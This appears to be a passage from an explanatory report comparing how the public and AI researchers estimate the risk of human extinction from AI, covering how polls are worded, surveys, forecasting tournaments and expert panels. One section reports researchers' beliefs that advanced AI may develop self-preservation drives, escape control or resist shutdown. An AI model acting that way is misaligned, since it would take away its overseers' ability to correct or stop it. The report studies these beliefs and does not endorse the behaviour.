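The extreme answers are also hard to convert into probabilities. If the 17% who answered "almost certain" in September 2026 all meant a probability of 90% or more, they alone would contribute at least 15 percentage points to the public's mean. In the 2018 survey, only 13% put the chance of extinction from all causes within a century at 50% or more. Opinion may have changed a lot in eight years, and Politico's question had no comparable deadline. But "almost certain" is also an odd way to describe a risk. Some people may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, which is how The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) presents the result, while others may have meant that there is almost certainly some risk.

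Someone who answers "significant" probably sees more danger than if they had answered "moderate", and a rising share of "significant" answers to an unchanged question would be evidence of rising alarm. But an average percentage calculated from worded answers would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions about what percentage each word stands for.

### Which threats come first

Rankings avoid some of these problems, because a person can rank nuclear war above AI without saying how likely either is. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42% would choose nuclear war and 4% would choose AI, which came last of the five specific threats. The other three were climate change, which came second, asteroids, and pandemics (8%).

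YouGov's respondents that month rated each threat separately, and nuclear weapons again came top. AI scored above alien invasions and infertility but below asteroid impacts. 80,000 Hours notes in its discussion of the poll that Toby Ord has put the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction at about one in a million. Since respondents rated such a remote threat as more likely than AI, the 44% who called AI a likely cause of extinction did not necessarily give it a substantial probability, and may have been judging how easily they could picture it.

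In Britain, the results depended on whether people saw AI on a list. In 2023, YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list. Elsey and Moss instead gave respondents in 2024 three blank spaces to name the most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years.

| Cause | Chosen from a list, 2023 | Named without prompting, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
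| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

Most people filled all three spaces in 2024, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, so every share should have risen. The shares for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events did. The share for nuclear weapons fell, but many people wrote "war" without specifying the weapons, and 75% mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction. The share for AI fell by almost half with no such explanation. Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group that also used blank spaces, found similar shares for AI of about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

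Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of extinction from AI themselves but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. In the American poll by Rethink Priorities, respondents guessed on average that 18% of the population thought extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely, twice the 9% who expressed that view themselves. This offers a little evidence for the second idea, because the gap could arise if some people hide their beliefs, but people may also just overestimate how worried others are.

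Nuclear war held a similar position in later rankings. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that in August 2025, 55% of Americans chose it when they could pick up to three causes, compared with 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic.

A low ranking for AI doesn't by itself contradict a high probability. If everyone thought extinction had a 20% chance of coming from nuclear war and a 15% chance of coming from AI, nobody would pick AI as the likeliest cause. As Elsey acknowledged in reply to a reader, AI could also be many people's second choice. But anyone who holds both views must accept a high total. A person who gives AI 15% and thinks nuclear war at least as likely faces a combined risk of at least 28% from those two alone, if they are independent:

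1 − (0.85 × 0.85) ≈ 0.28

If the June 2023 respondents ranked threats as the April ones did, then at least 46% of adults would give AI 15% or more but rank another threat above it, since half would give AI that much and only 4% would put it first. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids would raise the total probability further. YouGov found in 2023 that about half of Americans thought the end of the human race at least somewhat likely, but that was over the next thousand years. Many people who gave AI 15% or more had probably not considered what probabilities they would give the other threats.

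### Do people act on their answers?

The Argument, the magazine that published Jain's results, wrote in its headline that 25% of voters "think AI could end humanity and don't care". Its pollster asked 3,008 registered voters for their two most important issues, and 6% included AI. The 25% in the headline are the voters who called extinction likely (27% of the total) but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong, since a voter can care a great deal about her third most important issue. It is still striking that people who think a technology is likely to end humanity would rank two other issues above it. The published percentages are too rounded to tell whether these voters put AI in their top two more often than everyone else did.

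One possible explanation is that people don't firmly hold the beliefs they report. They have rarely thought about AI and extinction, so they come up with an answer on the spot that has no connection to their other opinions. Rethink Priorities warned that the questions in its own poll might be picking up such "pseudo-opinions". Another possible explanation is that people do believe AI is a serious danger but see little they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up the *Terminator* films and then said there was nothing he could do to control AI. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

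Helplessness could explain why people don't join campaigns or lie awake at night. It is a weaker explanation of The Argument's result, because naming an issue to a pollster takes little effort and doesn't require a plan. Most Americans also seem to think that the government has a role in AI, which makes it less likely that voters left AI out of their top two issues because they thought politicians couldn't solve it. The Los Angeles Times reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

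These policy answers are some evidence against the extreme form of the first reading, in which people answer at random. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development, more than the 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain. The two results are compatible, because a pause can make sense to someone who gives extinction only a small chance. Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more inclined to support a pause on some AI research, after adjusting for traits such as age, education and party. Random answers would not have produced this pattern. The 2023 YouGov results also suggest that the answers weren't random. Among people who never used AI tools, 37% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. Concern about nuclear weapons was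 almost identical in the two groups, so the frequent users weren't just people who say they are concerned about everything.

But a general dislike of AI could explain the link with support for a pause, even if people have no settled belief about extinction. In Rethink Priorities' analysis, everyday worry was more strongly related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. The report suggests that job losses are easier to imagine, and that people may think about them more because they feel able to prepare.

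The evidence best fits the view that many people are sincerely wary of AI but don't have a firm view of how likely it is to cause extinction. That would explain why they consistently support restrictions while the share calling extinction likely depends so much on the wording. The low priority people give AI is harder to interpret without a comparison. Americans most often name nuclear war as the threat most likely to end humanity. If few of them put it among their top two issues either, we could learn little about AI in particular from its low ranking.

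## What numbers do AI researchers give?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. These figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. The better-known median of 5% comes from its 2022 and 2023 surveys.

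### Four surveys and three wordings

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. In 2022 the invitations went to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. The 2023 survey added four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, which suggests the two years are still comparable.

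For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the results. Some people from these companies give high figures in public. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half in a video interview with the nonprofit Palisade Research, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through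 its own contacts, and a disproportionate number of them work on safety teams.

Since 2022, AI Impacts has randomly assigned its respondents different wordings of the extinction question. The general wording covers extinction or severe disempowerment caused by "future AI advances". Another is limited to a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, added in 2023, adds a 100-year limit to the general wording.

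| Wording | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2022 respondents | 2023 median | 2023 mean | 2023 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 15.7% | 149 | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 162 | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| General, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

AI researchers' estimates of the probability of disaster barely changed between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that time. But their combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

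Individual researchers disagree widely. Kauk points out that their answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, and the standard deviation for the general wording of the question was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean.

### Did researchers become more worried in 2024?

The median for the general wording doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The likely reason is heaping, the clustering of answers at round numbers. If many people answer 5%, many answer 10% and few answer anything in between, the median will almost certainly be 5% or 10%. It changes from 5% to 10% once more than half the sample answers 10% or more.

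In 2023, the share of researchers answering 10% or more was already close to half. It varied between 41.2% and 51.4% depending on the wording, and the published medians and sample sizes imply that it was between 44% and 48% for the three wordings together. In 2024 it was 51%. The median reaches 10% once more than half of researchers answer 10% or more, so a shift of roughly three to seven percentage points could have been enough to double it. Researchers were probably a little more worried in 2024, but nowhere near twice as worried.

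Across the three wordings in the 2024 results, 26% of the 1,489 researchers who answered put the probability at 25% or more.

### Why a narrower question got a higher answer

Failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. People could also deliberately use AI to build weapons that kill everyone, for example. A consistent person's answers must therefore satisfy

P(extinction because humans can't control AI) ≤ P(extinction from AI advances)

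with disempowerment counted on both sides. Yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave a median of 10%, and those who saw the broader one gave 5%. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. But AI Impacts had assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The same gap appeared in both years, and in 2023 the difference between the two means was about 2.7 times its standard error.

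This is probably partly because people often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s. In one experiment, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than a separate group gave to the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine. Similarly, a researcher asked about "future AI advances" may not think of any particular route to extinction, while the phrase "inability to control" supplies one.

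Some researchers may also have read the narrower question as conditional on humans losing control of advanced AI. Someone who thinks that loss of control has a 25% chance of happening, and that extinction or disempowerment has a 20% chance if it does, would then answer 20% instead of 5%.

The published results can't show which of these explanations is right, but the median changed as much when a cause was named as it did between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

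The conditional question asked researchers to divide 100% among the possible outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task. Among the 2,704 who answered it in 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general wording. The conditional mean should have been higher, unless researchers think weaker AI is more dangerous, because the question assumes that such machines exist. Both medians were 5%, so the difference comes from high answers. Someone can answer 50% to the general question without considering what the other 50% stands for, but to give the same answer to the conditional question, they must take those points away from better outcomes.

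### Self-selection, wording and sponsorship

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results, one reader argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have given different answers if they had. Grace and colleagues replied that a response rate of about 10% is normal for an invitation list of this size. But a normal response rate doesn't show that the people who responded are typical.

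Their other precautions are more relevant. The vague invitation gave unconcerned researchers little reason to stay away, and the $50 reward gave people a reason to respond regardless of their views on risk. In a small pilot, the payment had substantially raised the response rate. Very few people dropped out when they reached the extinction question. About 95% of respondents in 2023 and 94% in 2024 answered one of its three versions.

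Self-selection could easily have made the exact median wrong, but it is very unlikely that only a small fringe of the field thinks the risk is substantial. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view had been twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 34%, and the median would be below 10%. For their true share to be only 10%, they would have to have been more than nine times as likely to respond, which is hard to believe given the vague invitation.

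Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the wording, arguing that asking researchers for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea. This is partly right, since the gap between the general and "inability to control" wordings shows that researchers' answers depend on what a question brings to mind. But the question that put extremely good outcomes alongside extremely bad ones should have been much less prone to this problem, and 57.8% of researchers still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, as did 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

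The same article connects the survey to effective altruism, whose critics say that it distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Sponsors with a strong view can influence a survey by choosing what to ask and which results to emphasise. Grace and colleagues registered the survey and the planned analysis in advance, and AI Impacts has since published a reanalysis with open-source code. These steps make it harder to manipulate the results, but they don't address the choice of questions.

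In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that misunderstandings have made the surveys look less credible than they are, and blames this partly on her terse write-up in 2022. For example, the small number of answers that year is a less serious weakness than it seems. Only 149 people answered the general wording in 2022, but nearly nine times as many answered it in 2023, and both the median and the mean were almost identical.

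A more serious problem, which Grace and colleagues raise themselves, is that researchers' forecasts depend heavily on phrasing, even when the subject is AI progress. In 2023, the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. The two are nearly the same achievement, since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. If changing one word moves researchers' forecasts about their own field by half a century, they probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind.

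### Why few researchers name extinction as their main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in reply to an open question, Portfolio reports. Respondents had to raise the subject themselves, so Scientific American's complaint doesn't apply to this result. At first sight, the result also makes the AI Impacts results look wrong.

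But researchers, like the public, can rank extinction low among their concerns and still give it a substantial probability. If 100 researchers all gave extinction from AI a 5% or even 10% chance, but each named a likelier harm such as false information as their main concern, the share naming extinction would be zero.

AI Impacts' respondents show the same pattern. In 2024, 83% of them thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The same researchers gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, so a person can be concerned about both false information and catastrophe.

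The answers of researchers with high estimates are harder to explain. If O'Donovan's respondents held the same views as AI Impacts' respondents, 26% of them would put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more, yet only 3% named existential risk first. At least 23% would then have an estimate that high and still name something else first. Some may expect the disaster to come long after problems that already exist. Others may have named "loss of control" or "concentration of power", which a coder could put in a different category. And some probably don't take their own estimates very seriously. The samples and methods also differ, so the true share could be smaller.

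A smaller poll from October 2026 also found both alarm and optimism. The news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had written AI papers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible, while 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. Because the poll had so few respondents and recorded answers in words rather than probabilities, it's only weak evidence that opinion has moved since 2024.

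### Is it a matter of knowledge?

Severin Field's 2025 survey examined the reasons for the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical terms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* identifies two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster see future AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation without anyone intending it.

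| Statement | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

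"AGI" here means AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. The first and third rows add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both. They think the risks are exaggerated but that researchers should still worry about them, which is reasonable for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and often hears people say 50%.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Field concludes that advocates of AI safety would do well to start by explaining such concepts.

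This doesn't show that knowledge causes concern, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the arguments silly have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Grace and colleagues also found higher estimates among participants who had thought more about AI risk, which could have the same explanation. The comparison between professions in Field's survey is also unreliable. Safety researchers rejected the statement about turning AIs off far more firmly than academics did, but they made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety.

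In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, for what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. They spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, which suggests that ignorance of the arguments was not the main cause of their disagreement.

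This suggests that the disagreement comes from something deeper than unfamiliar terms, at least among people willing to take part in such a project. The results don't show how common either view is, because the organisers chose people for their views. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, while the concerned group consisted of domain experts, so 0.12% is not the estimate of sceptical AI researchers. Many AI researchers who doubt the risk took no part in the debate.

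### Which expert number?

Studies of experts also use outcomes much milder than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, which has several rounds so that people can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% probability of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. An expert could give all 18 risks a high probability and still think that extinction is extremely unlikely.

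There is no single expert number to compare with the public's. The American public's median in June 2023 was 15%. That was three times the AI researchers' median that autumn on the generally worded question, but only one and a half times their median on the question about control, although both questions were put to the same pool of researchers in the same month. It was five times the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, and 125 times the 0.12% from the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration.

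## What happens when the public and experts answer the same question?

In two large studies that asked the public and experts identical questions about AI disasters, the public gave lower probabilities. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% among the public and 3% among AI experts. In 2026, a larger panel estimated the probability of a far smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public's median was 35% and the experts' was 62%. The public appears three times as worried as AI researchers only when the figures come from separate surveys that worded their questions and recruited their samples differently.

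### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another of the institute's summaries swaps these numbers, but the raw data contain 88 superforecasters' answers on extinction from AI, so more than 80 superforecasters must have taken part. Only 29 AI experts answered that question. The remaining experts specialised in other threats or in existential risk generally.

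Ezra Karger described the procedure in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each had both superforecasters and experts, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total.

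Everyone had to forecast the main risks, including extinction from AI, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered everything from people being annoyed by AI to the end of humanity.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers tied most of the money to other things. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. According to *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, participants could also earn money for correctly forecasting intermediate events, such as a small pandemic, and for correctly guessing other participants' forecasts, a technique called reciprocal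 scoring. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to understand the other side, but someone can be very good at guessing other people's opinions about AI without knowing much about AI.

The public sample, made up of college graduates largely from the UK and the US, took no part in these discussions. The institute surveyed them separately on a subset of the questions and didn't collect their reasons.

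### The public's 2% and the experts' 3%

The experts' and superforecasters' medians below are from the end of the tournament.

| Extinction from AI by | Public | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |

For every date, the public's median lies between the experts' and the superforecasters'. It is close to the experts' median for 2050 and 2100, and is about 33 times the superforecasters' median for 2050 and about 5 times for 2100. On seeing such results, Karger first thought that he could have just asked random people on the internet.

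For 2030 the public seems far less worried than the experts, with a median of 0.001% compared with 0.02%, but this difference is fragile. About half the sample answered 0.001% or less for 2030, yet the median for 2050 was 1%. Few people in the 2018 survey typed a number between 0 and 1, and the answers for 2030 probably bunched in the same way, at or near zero and at 1%, with the median falling between the two groups. If so, a small increase in the number of worried people could have raised the median to 1%, fifty times the experts' figure. This is roughly what happened with nuclear war, for which the public's median probability of extinction by 2030 was 1%.

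The 2100 comparison has a different weakness because it included few AI experts. Apart from two very low answers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly between about 0.1% and nearly 100% on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. For 29 answers spread like this, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from a little under 1% to a little under 10%. The public's 2% is well inside that range, so the tournament can't show whether AI experts are more worried than college graduates or equally worried.

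The table also compares the public's initial answers with the experts' final ones, which came after four months of debate. The public answered without discussion, and nobody knows how debate would have changed its answers. Its 2% is better compared with the medians for 2100 from the first stage, before any discussion, which were 6% for the AI experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. On this comparison, the public's estimate is a third of the AI experts' instead of two thirds.

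It isn't clear why the experts' median halved. Karger suggested that the superforecasters may have persuaded them or that the news at the time may have reassured them. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the change may also be partly due to which experts stayed.

A more serious problem is that tournament participants saw a list of earlier forecasts with the AI question. Four of the seven entries were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. It is unclear whether the public sample saw this list too. If it did, its 2% median may partly reflect experts' earlier forecasts, and the closeness of the two medians would be weak evidence of what people believe on their own. The list can't have completely determined the answers, since the superforecasters saw it and still gave a median of 0.5% before talking to anyone. But people who forecast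 as a serious hobby are probably better than most at ignoring numbers they are shown.

The match may also depend on asking for percentages. When the institute asked the public sample again using a different response format, the median estimate for AI fell to one in 30 million. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters.

### Disagreement within each group

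Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, but the superforecasters' median differed from the AI experts' median by less than a factor of 10.

Comparing a whole range with a gap between medians is a little unfair, because a single extreme answer, such as the superforecasters' lowest, can greatly widen the range. But measures that give less weight to the extremes, such as the range of the middle half of answers, still typically show a spread of a factor of ten or more within each group. The AI experts agreed with one another somewhat more than the superforecasters did about 2100, but the experts' answers about 2030 covered roughly ten orders of magnitude.

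A simplified example shows how much the groups overlap when answers vary this widely. Suppose that the public's and AI experts' estimates each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with medians of 2% and 3%, and that about two thirds of each group are within a factor of 100 of their median. A random member of the public would then give a higher estimate than a random AI expert 48% of the time. With the same spread, a superforecaster would give a higher estimate than an AI expert 38% of the time, even though the medians differ by a factor of eight. The real distributions are less smooth, but a person's group is clearly a poor guide to their estimate.

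Months of argument did little to close the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views, and they think participants acted more like people seeking support for their existing beliefs than like neutral judges of evidence. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

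Experts don't give higher numbers for every risk. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, their median was 0.004%, virtually the same as the superforecasters'. Records of past asteroid impacts help with that estimate, and no such record exists for AI.

Doubt about whether advanced AI will arrive doesn't explain most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose to 1%, still a third of what the AI experts gave without that assumption.

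Some participants doubted that the experts were well qualified. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so other teams may have had better-qualified members. If he was right about the experts in general, the tournament compared the public with people who had read and written about AI risk, not with people who build AI.

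### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), avoids several of these problems. It began in June 2025 and collects forecasts about AI from the same people roughly once a month. It started with more than 300 experts, including 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

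Most of the public members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. They should represent the public better than the tournament's college graduates did. But people who answer questions about AI every month probably come to think about it more than most people do.

Fewer than half of LEAP's experts are computer scientists or work in industry, so "expert" again means something broader than "AI researcher". This seems to matter less than one might expect. The institute compared the forecasts of different kinds of expert in the first three waves of questions, and only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

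The question about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion comes from Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters gave by far the lowest estimates of extinction in the tournament, but their median here is the highest of the three groups, so they do not generally give low numbers.

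The public may have given a lower number because it expects less capable AI than the experts do, as answers to LEAP's other questions suggest. For this to explain the whole gap, the public would have to put the chance that AI will be able to cause such an event at a little over half the experts' figure. Or the two groups may have pictured different events. The forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Someone who imagines a failed power grid will find $100 billion of damage by 2050 much easier to believe in than someone who imagines a robot uprising will. The institute also collects written explanations, which should make it possible to check what each group pictured.

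The public's lower estimate for this event can't be used as its estimate for a global catastrophe, which here, as in the tournament, means the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is about 16 million times as many deaths as the 50 in the smaller event. The institute's summary of the wave gives catastrophe forecasts only for experts, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

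| Global catastrophe from AI by | Experts' median, slow progress | Experts' median, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both columns are conditional. The experts' unconditional estimate for 2100 is presumably between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely they consider each scenario and the ones in between. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two thirds of the total risk to AI.

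The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, which is higher than the estimate from LEAP's experts even in the rapid scenario. The tournament's superforecasters said 2%, the same as LEAP's experts in the slow scenario. The lower estimates from LEAP's experts are surprising, because they answered after almost four more years of fast progress in AI. The most likely explanation is that the tournament's experts had typically made a career of studying existential risks, whereas LEAP recruits from a much wider range of professions. A survey organiser can therefore make the public look more or less worried than experts by choosing different experts.

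### Less powerful AI, and fewer hopes for it

Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered how much AI will change society and whether the changes will be good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) measures the size of the change on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

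Panel members assigned probabilities to the levels that AI might reach by 2040. The institute had asked the same question in Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, so it could see how much people's answers had changed. The first two rows of the table give the average expected level among people who answered both times.

| Forecast or opinion | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected level by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.18 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
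| Expected level by 2040, asked in 2026 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median year) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

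The public's average forecast rose by only 0.07 of a level in nine months. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, roughly halving the gap between those two groups. The gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. These averages warrant caution because about three quarters of participants ended up within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% moved down by more than a level.

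The eight-hour question refers to a benchmark by the research organisation METR, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The public expects AI to reach eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts do and nine years later than the superforecasters. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was tasks of 3 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. That result was 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours.

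The public expects less from AI than the experts do, and is less likely to expect a good result. These views are compatible, since weak AI wouldn't cure many diseases but could still harm friendships and make people worse at thinking for themselves. The public is about as pessimistic as the experts about AI's effect on relationships, but the experts also expect large benefits. 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public.

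The 58% not counted in the 42.0% includes people who expect no effect, an even mixture of good and bad, or harm, as well as those who don't know. The superforecasters were the group most likely to expect a positive effect, at 69.8%, and they also gave the highest probability of a deadly or very costly AI event. A person can expect AI to do a great deal of good and also think it will probably cause at least one disaster. Polls on whether people feel positive or negative about AI and estimates of the probability of catastrophe are therefore poor guides to each other.

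### A comparison on machine consciousness

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) also found similar forecasts and different attitudes, but on a quite different question. It surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. The survey, conducted in May 2024, asked both groups when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. This question is not directly about extinction, but it also concerns an unprecedented event that nobody has a track record in predicting.

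Some respondents saw fixed dates and gave a probability for each.

| AI has subjective experience | Public median | AI researchers' median |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

Others saw fixed probabilities and gave a year for each. Combining both kinds of answer, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' median forecasts. The averages were also close, which matters because a study can find no significant difference simply by being too small to detect one. For 2100, the public's mean was 58% and the researchers' was 61%. As in the tournament, opinions varied far more within each group than between the groups. The standard deviation within each group was about 35 percentage points, roughly ten times the gap between the means.

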